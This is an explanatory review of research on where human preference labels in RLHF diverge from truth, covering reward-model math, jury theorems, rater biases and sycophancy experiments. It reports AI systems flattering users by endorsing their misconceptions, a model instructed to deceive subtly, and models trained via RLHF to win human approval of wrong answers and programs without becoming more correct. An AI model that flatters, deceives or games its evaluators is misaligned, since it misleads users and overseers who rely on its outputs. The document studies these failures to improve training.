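# Where human preference labels stop tracking truth, and how to find those domains before training

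## Preference labels and what it means for them to track truth

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a question as readily as answer it. They then put it through further rounds of training, called post-training. Part of post-training has long relied on people's opinions. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and records which answer is better, and this record is called a preference label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many of these labels to build a system that scores answers, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

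RLHF developed around goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with answering who is president of the United States. Only the question about the president has a correct answer, but raters can use the same procedure to label both, and a label that favors the wrong name looks exactly like any other.

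When software can check an answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers can now reward the model for passing the check instead of relying on raters. But Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. Raters' opinions therefore probably matter most in domains that have no automatic check, where wrong labels are also hardest to catch.

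### From a pair of answers to a training signal

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper on the role of raters, Coyne (2026) divides the RLHF pipeline into four steps. First, raters compare or rank outputs. Second, if several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the combined labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but Coyne argues that almost all of the same analysis applies to them.

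The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. To fit the scores, the training procedure looks for values that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which for each pair means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Only differences count: adding ten to every answer's score changes nothing, so a single score means little by itself.

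A label also carries very little information about the rater's reasons. If a rater prefers one of two answers to a medical prompt, the label doesn't show how much caution or brevity mattered. Accuracy is only one of several factors, and the reward model has to infer its weight from many choices. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

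### Label accuracy and the sign of the reward

Only pairs in which one answer is more accurate than the other can show whether preference labels track truth. Label accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the label picks the more accurate answer. A decoupled domain is a kind of question for which label accuracy is near or below one half. Measuring label accuracy requires verified items, which are pairs where someone has established the more accurate answer without relying on the raters. A sample of verified items is enough.

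Consider the simplest possible domain, in which each prompt has one true answer and one false one, and raters pick the true one with probability a. Write d for the reward gap, r(true) − r(false). The average loss is

−a log σ(d) − (1 − a) log σ(−d),

and it reaches its minimum where σ(d) = a, which gives d = log(a/(1 − a)). At 60% label accuracy the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. At 40% it is −0.41, and training now pays for the false answer. The reward model fits both sets of labels equally well, so nothing in the fit itself gives the second case away.

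The effect of that gap on the language model depends on how strongly training favours high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard objective, which favours high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. This multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by (a/(1 − a))^β. Suppose the model starts out evenly split and β is 5, a value chosen only for illustration. If 60% of labels favour the true answer, the odds become about 7.6 to 1, and the model gives the true answer 88% of the time. If only 40% do, it gives the true answer 12% of the time. In both cases, training turns a fairly small majority among the raters into a much larger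 one in the model's answers. The effect is smaller if the model was already confident before RLHF, because multiplying a probability close to zero still leaves it small.

Real prompts allow many true and many false answers, so label accuracy below one half is a serious warning that training will favour false answers, but not quite proof. Shapira and colleagues show that one class of answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score, because a few heavy losses outweigh many narrow wins. For example, one true answer might compete with ten equally common false ones. Nine of them beat it 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99% of the time. Label accuracy is then about 46%, yet the false answers score slightly worse on average than the true one. Very light training would help the true answer a little, but harder training would favour the nine plausible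 false answers, because the factor e^(βr) gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers.

The same paper also measured the gap in public reward models, using factual questions in which the user signals a mistaken belief. For each question, the researchers generated 64 sycophantic answers, which endorsed the mistake, and 64 answers that corrected it. The sycophantic answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The sign of the gap therefore predicted which way the model would move.

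### What happens when more raters vote

An obvious response to unreliable raters is to hire more of them. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, that each voter is right with the same probability, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows.

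If five raters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68%. The table extends this calculation to 25 raters and to raters who are right only 40% of the time. It also gives the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model would fit if the developer trained on the majority vote.

| Raters voting | Majority right, each rater 60% | Reward gap | Majority right, each rater 40% | Reward gap |
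|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.41 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | +0.77 | 32% | −0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | +1.71 | 15% | −1.71 |

Voting therefore magnifies whatever tendency the raters already have. In a decoupled domain, collecting 25 labels per item instead of one makes the dataset more consistent, but the resulting reward model favors the false answer about four times as strongly.

Even the encouraging half of the table assumes that raters err independently, which they seldom do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because their votes have common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, or even noise and heat in the room. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence links votes in all courtroom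 cases and in many expert panels. If the evidence misleads one juror, it will tend to mislead the rest. Raters of AI answers share at least the text in front of them, so a fluent but false paragraph can mislead them all in the same way.

According to the encyclopedia entry, people may be right more often than not overall and still be mostly wrong on particular types of task. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on items where the circumstances lead people towards the truth and almost certain to be wrong where they lead people away from it. Where they point neither way, the majority is right half the time. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on three quarters of the items and 15% of the time on the remaining quarter, which averages to 60%. A majority of 25 raters would be correct on only about 75% of items, compared with 85% if each rater were right 60%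 of the time on every item, and adding thousands more raters would not raise that figure. The majority would be wrong almost every time on the bad quarter, and anyone who looked only at the 60% average would miss that labels there are badly decoupled from truth.

Replacing human raters with LLM judges does not make errors independent. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a human, and developers often combine several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent ones because their errors were correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors can remain dependent even when each judge is highly accurate, so combining accurate judges does not guarantee a useful panel.

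### Three reasons why labels fail

Low label accuracy can have different causes. Raters may be unable to tell which answer is right. They may be able to tell, or nearly so, but favour the other answer because of its style or their prior beliefs. Or the question may have no settled answer, in which case accuracy is the wrong measure for the label.

When raters are ignorant but not biased, their labels move towards random choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives some idea of how this affects training. The study randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs in a public preference dataset. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the reward margin between chosen and rejected answers for one of the two reward models tested, and swapping about 33% halved it for the other. The usual quality measure, how often the reward model picks the preferred answer, had fallen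 by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped. At 50%, the labels carried no information, but the reward model still ordered answers by length. Noise in a domain where raters cannot judge answers may therefore leave room for an irrelevant preference in the reward model.

Human raters have these preferences themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites earlier findings that longer answers tend to win in preference datasets. It also tested reward models on pairs of answers that isolated such features, and found that the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A reward model can therefore be more biased than the people who trained it. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater might favour a sycophantic answer. The rater may know that the user is mistaken but like the more supportive reply, or may share the mistake and pick the answer that looks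 true. They conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If so, separate raters would be a partial remedy, but they would help much less with a misconception that most people hold.

Questions without a settled answer need different treatment. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Plank, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements, and the rest reflected real differences in what people wanted from an answer. Many public datasets hide this disagreement because they keep only one rater's label or a single consensus label for each pair. Some ratings may not express a stable view at all. In the harm ratings examined in *RLHF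 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the researchers counted only the more self-consistent raters.

Coyne uses the rater's role to decide when truth is the right standard. Raters may be extending the designers' judgment to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. A label can track the truth about the world only when the rater gives evidence about a factual matter. Instructions often don't specify which role the rater has. For example, a rater asked "Which answer do you prefer?" can honestly choose a false answer because it is friendlier.

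In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide the problem more finely, using 132 publications and ten interviews to derive five sources of bad labels: raters who break the instructions, instructions that say too little, items that contain too little information, dependence on personal values or beliefs, and raters from the wrong population. They argue that each source needs its own remedy, and that managers who treat every disagreement as carelessness end up rejecting good workers. Sincere misconceptions fit this scheme awkwardly. They would presumably count as a matter of belief, but the remedies suggested for that source are clearer instructions and a better set of categories, which don't teach a rater the missing fact.

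### Agreement is not accuracy, and an expert is not the truth

Most labelling teams measure inter-rater agreement (how often raters give the same label to the same item) rather than accuracy, because agreement needs no answer key. Harvey and colleagues object that agreement shows at most that a measurement is repeatable. Raters can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread the instructions in the same way.

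If two independent raters are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% whether p is 0.9 or 0.1. High agreement therefore rules out random guessing, but it cannot separate a domain where raters are nearly always right from one where they are nearly always wrong. Several of the managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement need not mean correct labels, but pursued it anyway because outsiders expect to see it. Low agreement is ambiguous too. Coyne notes that agreement is a sensible check when raters are reporting facts, but not when their task is to represent a population that disagrees.

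The common alternative is to compare labels with "gold" answers, which often come from experts. This is better, but an expert's opinion is still a stand-in for the truth. Two people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that if gold answers don't represent the concept in question, comparing labels with them will systematically miss the errors it is meant to catch. Experts in a field also tend to share training and evidence, so agreement among ten of them may count for much less than agreement among ten independent judges.

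How good the stand-in is depends on the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes logical, empirical and normative facts. When logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, a logical fact determines the correct answer, although they may fail to see it. When climate scientists predict the average surface temperature in 2100, there will be a correct answer, but today's evidence may not determine it. When a parliament decides whether to spend more on health, the correct choice depends partly on normative facts, whose existence some critics doubt. Crowdworkers, paid online raters whom companies hire without regard to their knowledge of the subject, often disagree with experts about the same answers. How much of that disagreement is the crowd's error depends on how often experts in that field turn out to be right when someone can check their judgments.

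## Everyday facts and common misconceptions

Everyday facts, such as how often to water a snake plant or whether sound travels through a vacuum, are a convenient place to start comparing labels with the truth. Anyone can look them up, so researchers can easily build verified items and seldom have to rely on an expert's opinion instead. In most of the experiments, raters lean towards the truth on these familiar subjects, but often only slightly, and an answer's tone or list of sources can sway them about as much as its accuracy.

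### Overall scores and factual errors

In an early test, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) collected answers to ordinary requests to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction.

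The researchers then predicted the overall score from the errors using Lasso, a regression method that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten error types kept a weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request had much smaller ones. The other four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so their zero weights don't show that people are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

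The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters don't mind such errors much, or that they don't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations, because crowdworkers also labeled the errors, and a predictor measured with many mistakes tends to get too small a weight. Crowdworkers seemed to find facts hard to judge. Their agreement was lowest for factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and highest for refusals (0.94). As an attention check, the researchers also paired some answers with the wrong prompt and told crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, apparently because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

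In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex ones. These instructions could change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers' count | Authors' count |
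|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported a little over half as many factual errors as the study's authors did in cautious answers, about a fifth as many in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They missed these errors even though their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They were paid 60 pence to check two answers for a full list of error types, so they had little reason to spend long checking facts.

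The authors' counts are imprecise because the 300 examples are split across five styles, with about 60 in each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two answers, so it would be unwise to conclude that assertive instructions made the models less accurate. The gap between the crowdworkers and the authors is much too large to be explained by small samples, although the authors concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

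Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. This doesn't establish what causes what. A firm tone may make an answer seem better, or people may call an answer assertive because they already think it is good. A model that knows a subject well might also write about it both better and more firmly. The hidden instructions provide weak evidence that tone affects scores, since the cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter, so tone may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

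Crowdworkers who checked an answer for errors before scoring its overall quality gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than people who judged quality alone. Asking raters about accuracy first may therefore give it more weight in their labels, but only for errors they can find.

### Misconceptions of increasing difficulty

Product descriptions and how-to guides contain many claims at once, which makes it hard to say why a rater missed a particular error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a cleaner comparison in which a user states one false belief and asks for a comment. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health fads and TruthfulQA together, the latter being a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one author checked.

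For each misconception, the researchers wrote a sycophantic answer that argued persuasively that the user was right and an explained correction that said why the user was wrong. They also wrote bare corrections such as "I don't think that's right." Five crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction for each misconception, giving 1,330 labels. The researchers told them not to check outside sources, because they wanted to see how people do when they must rely on what they know. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconception, which should have made them more reliable.

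The crowdworkers generally preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, showed a similar pattern. It usually scored explained corrections above sycophantic answers, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. It scored sycophantic answers above corrections without explanations 95% of the time.

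The 95% figure is easy to misread because a one-line denial is a poor reply to someone who has asked for a comment, and a reward model trained to favor helpful replies could score it low for that reason alone. The figure still matters for training, since a model that learns only to contradict people briefly will score badly. But it applies only to the reward model, because the crowdworkers never saw the bare corrections. The 45% figure is the better guide to how truthful replies compare with persuasive false ones, although it rests on only about 33 misconceptions.

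That comparison was also deliberately unequal. The researchers told a model to deceive its reader subtly, sampled 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They did not describe a comparable search for the best correction. The result shows how raters judge falsehoods optimised to please, which they would seldom meet in an ordinary labelling job. These falsehoods may be closer to what raters would face late in training, when the model has learned what scores well.

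The difficulty levels also need careful interpretation, because they are based on Claude 2's own estimates. Sharma and colleagues asked the model whether each claim was true and ranked the claims by the probability it gave to "true". The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest includes "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true. The eight levels are roughly equal in size, so about the first six differ only in how close to zero the model's estimate was. Sharma and colleagues treat the measure as an imperfect proxy for how likely people are to believe a claim, and they note that people did worse at higher levels.

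Part of that decline could come from faults in the list, since its authors acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. A model will tend to give true claims a high probability, so these should fall mostly in the hardest levels, and a rater who sided with the user on them would be right. The hardest level includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which is not plainly false. A few such claims among 33 would make the labels look noticeably worse than they are.

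Claude 2's reward model preferred truth only imperfectly, but using it to choose among answers still helped. The researchers sampled up to 4,096 answers to each misconception from the model they had told to deceive, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The more answers they sampled, the more often the chosen answer was truthful. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect selector would have failed about 25% of the time, because in those cases no sampled answer was truthful.

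### Citations and signs of confidence

A citation should be a better cue to truth than a firm tone, because a reader can check it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for assistants that search the web. Visitors to a public website asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for one. The site collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

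For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split each answer into claims and to check whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added these counts to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. In simplified form,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃),

where m is the difference in strength between the two models, and each x is how many more supporting, irrelevant or contradicting citations A has than B, rescaled to make the features comparable. A coefficient β is therefore the change in the log-odds of winning for each extra unit of that kind of citation.

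Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57.1% (coefficient 0.285), and a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations raises it to about 56.8% (coefficient 0.273). The coefficient for contradicting citations was not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of all the votes, a one-unit lead in length raises the chance to about 58% (coefficient 0.334).

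The data are observational, so these figures don't show that adding one irrelevant link to an answer would win it more votes. Answers with many citations may differ in other ways that people like. A unit on the rescaled measure may also represent different numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations. An irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false, and many of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the claim or said something slightly different. The result concerns whether people reward real support for a claim, which is only indirectly related to label accuracy.

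*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of experiment that Miroyan and colleagues could not run. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions and was randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations with the answers. Some people received links from a relevant web search, and others received links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised people's trust in the answers. The paper reports that even random citations did so, although people trusted those less than valid ones. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

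The two studies probably differ on irrelevant sources because a random link is much easier to catch than a page on the right subject that doesn't quite support the claim. Someone who asks about the moon can see that a link about mortgages is wrong, but would have to open the page on the right subject to notice a problem. The experiment also found no significant difference in trust between one citation and five, so some of the apparent advantage of heavily cited answers on the public website may come from something other than the number of links.

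*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment comparing the effects of apparent confidence and correctness. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. In the wrong gardening answer, for example, the chatbot told the user to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Some screenshots also carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of correctness.

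On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. People who saw a confidence indicator gave an average rating of 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The effects of correctness and displayed confidence did not interact significantly. If they add together, a correct answer marked as uncertain would get about the same rating as a wrong answer marked as confident.

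Ratings of correct and wrong answers differed by only about 0.16 standard deviations, which would give poor preference labels. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer only about 55% of the time. Real preference labels should be somewhat better, since a rater who sees both answers side by side can notice that they conflict and consider which is right. The experiment also used only one question per topic.

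After collecting these ratings, Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer was correct. The gap in trust between correct and wrong answers grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to almost two, and the type of confidence or source label no longer made a significant difference. These people evidently cared about accuracy but couldn't tell which answers were correct. This supports the more charitable reading of the 2023 study, that raters gave factual errors little weight because they didn't notice them. It also suggests that giving raters the verified answer would help more than reminding them that truth matters.

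### Do the effects persist?

Language models have improved since 2023, and the plain errors in those early answers are rarer now, but the cues that mislead people have changed less. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

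Fein and colleagues also tested the same reward models on questions each could already answer, adding a wrong answer proposed by the user. The models favoured that wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the worst rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. The researchers could reduce the penalty for hedging by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the text, but when they tried this for harmful agreement with the user, they could not reduce it without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

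The pattern for length is different. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. Developers trained several newer ones on data meant to remove that preference, and these penalise long answers, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. A list of misleading cues based on older models can therefore be out of date, or even get the direction of a bias wrong.

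Reward models can have biases that their raters lack, so evidence about people's own labels matters more here. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an LLM judge to examine three sets of human labels: HH-RLHF (an Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers), Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts) and Community Alignment (with raters from five countries). The judge decided whether each answer agreed with a claim it should have challenged, or strongly challenged a valid claim.

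They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak. The preferred answer wrongly agreed with the user more often than the rejected one, but the gap was only 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But these gaps are measured over all pairs, including the 80–87% in which the two answers did not differ on this point. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how often raters chose the better answer when only one answer had the fault.

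| Dataset | Avoided wrong agreement | Avoided wrong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 42% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

The labels look worse when counted this way. Raters in all three datasets tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted the user, but when the user needed correcting, raters chose the better answer at most half the time. Raters who lean towards agreement whether or not the user is right would be expected to produce this pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded.

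The table is only a rough measure of label accuracy. It includes moral claims and users' views of themselves as well as facts. Different LLM judges agreed on only 71–78% of decisions about whether an answer wrongly agreed with the user, and random mistakes by the judge would pull the table's percentages towards 50%. Raters may have preferred an answer for some unrelated strength. The differences between datasets suggest that raters' circumstances matter. In Chatbot Arena, for instance, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to a false claim when the user seemed open to disagreement.

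*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Those conversations made participants' attitudes more extreme, so the result may not apply to simple facts. But it suggests that the independent crowdworkers in the misconception experiment had an easier task than people who judge replies to their own views.

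A correction can also fail because the reader doesn't recognise it as one. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers sometimes read replies that disputed a user's factual error as neutral or even affirming. Labels on such replies could look like a preference for flattery when the rater had only missed the disagreement. A clearer correction might do better, but it would also be blunter.

### Difficulty and style as predictors

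Difficulty alone only pushes labels towards random choice. Label accuracy falls below one half only when something leads raters to prefer the false answer, such as a more confident tone, a longer list of sources, agreement with the user, or a misconception the raters share.

In a simple model, knowledge and style each add to the log-odds that a rater picks the true answer. Suppose the false answer has a style advantage of 0.3, about the size of the citation and length coefficients found by Miroyan and colleagues. On an easy question, where raters would otherwise be right 80% of the time, label accuracy falls to about 75%, and training still favours the truth. On a hard question, where they would otherwise be right 55% of the time, it falls to about 48%, and in the simplest case training now favours the false answer.

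A developer who wants to predict failures before training can measure style more easily than accuracy, because software can count citations and hedges in every pair without knowing which answer is true. But a difference in style is a warning only if the false answers tend to have the style raters prefer. If a model hedges mainly when it is wrong, a preference for confident answers will help raters choose the true one. The developer therefore still needs a sample of verified items to check whether confidence and accuracy go together in that domain.

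Difficulty is harder to measure because it depends on what the raters know. A language model's confidence is a convenient substitute, but Claude 2 already gave most of the misconceptions almost no chance of being true, even though people may still believe many of them. A stronger model's confidence would probably differ even less from one misconception to another. Asking a small group of raters the questions directly, before they see any polished answers, would show more clearly what they know.

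Raters are poor judges of what helps them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated information with help from an AI that used different rhetorical patterns. The pattern they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the one that improved it most ranked only in the middle in preference.

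## Reading comprehension and programming

The experiments on everyday facts mostly measured how people react to a fixed set of answers, and they provide less evidence about how those reactions change as a model trains. Reading tests and programming problems are better suited to studying that change because each item has an answer key. Researchers can count how often a model is right, and how often people think it is right, before and after RLHF.

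Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison on two public benchmarks. QuALITY asks questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Only the APPS answer key is computed, since the QuALITY key is based on the majority answer of people who read the whole text without a time limit.

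### Approval and correctness side by side

For each reading question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases of their own. The raters earned more money for correct verdicts, so they had more reason to look for mistakes than most crowdworkers do.

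Wen and colleagues report four quantities:

- Correctness is the share of outputs that match the key. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.
- Human approval is the share of outputs that raters judge to be correct, with a stated confidence above 50%.
- The error rate is the share of outputs that raters misjudge in either direction.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve.

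The researchers trained two reading models, one against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and the other against one built from people's verdicts on QuALITY answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to build a third reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Human raters did all the judging in the final comparison.

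| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on QuALITY | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates compare the same questions before and after training, counting only those the model got wrong both times. Raters were no less diligent after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task. The programming result has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.049), as expected with ten raters.

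The worked example below uses invented numbers, close to the programming results, to show how approval can rise while correctness stays flat.

| Out of 100 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 23 | 23 |
| Correct but rejected | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong but approved | 19 | 33 |
| Wrong and rejected | 46 | 32 |
| **Total correct** | **35** | **35** |
| **Total approved** | **42** | **56** |

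After training, the model solves exactly as many problems as before, but a developer who sees only the last row would conclude that it had improved by a third. The raters' mistakes have risen from 31 to 45, and their false positive rate from 29% to 51%. Only 41% of approved programs are now correct, down from 55%.

The real figures can be split in the same way. Each additional approval adds a mistake if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is right. If correctness stayed exactly flat, the increase in wrong approvals is half the sum of the changes in approval and error. For programming that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 per 100 programs, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. For the reading model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, about 8 of the 9 extra approvals went to wrong answers. The other reading model gained about 11 approvals of wrong answers per 100 answers and lost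 about 5 approvals of right answers.

Approval is a verdict on one answer, whereas a preference label compares two, but approval error rates can be roughly converted into label accuracy. Suppose a rater judges a right and a wrong answer separately, picks the one that passes, and chooses at random if both verdicts are the same. When half of all answers are correct, as was roughly true on the reading task, label accuracy equals one minus the error rate. It falls from 59% to 52% for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and from 57% to about 42% for the other, which would make reading a decoupled domain. A real rater might do better by seeing both answers together.

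### A dispute over the training

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF produces this gap. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that each story was cut to roughly its first 500 tokens during training. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86–88% of the time they didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models were not given the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound correct but can't learn to be correct.

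Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both models, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original, accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%. When they put the shortened stories back, the newer model hardly beat guessing, so access to the text seems to explain most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two setups.

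*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues defending their design. They argue that many companies outside the leading labs also have to shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward models imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long document. The second point reasonably describes some labelling jobs, but the study's own raters had the story, and the original paper did not mention that the reward models lacked it.

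The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but less so for programming. The code shortened about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. The critique also doesn't change the finding that, before any RLHF, raters with the text in front of them misjudged more than 40% of answers to a question with two options.

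### Time and the cost of checking

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave some readers 45 seconds with the passage, enough to skim or search for a keyword. These readers answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Readers without a time limit matched the answer key 91.2% of the time. They had helped to set the key, which inflates their score, but the majority vote of a fresh group still matched it on 93.5% of questions.

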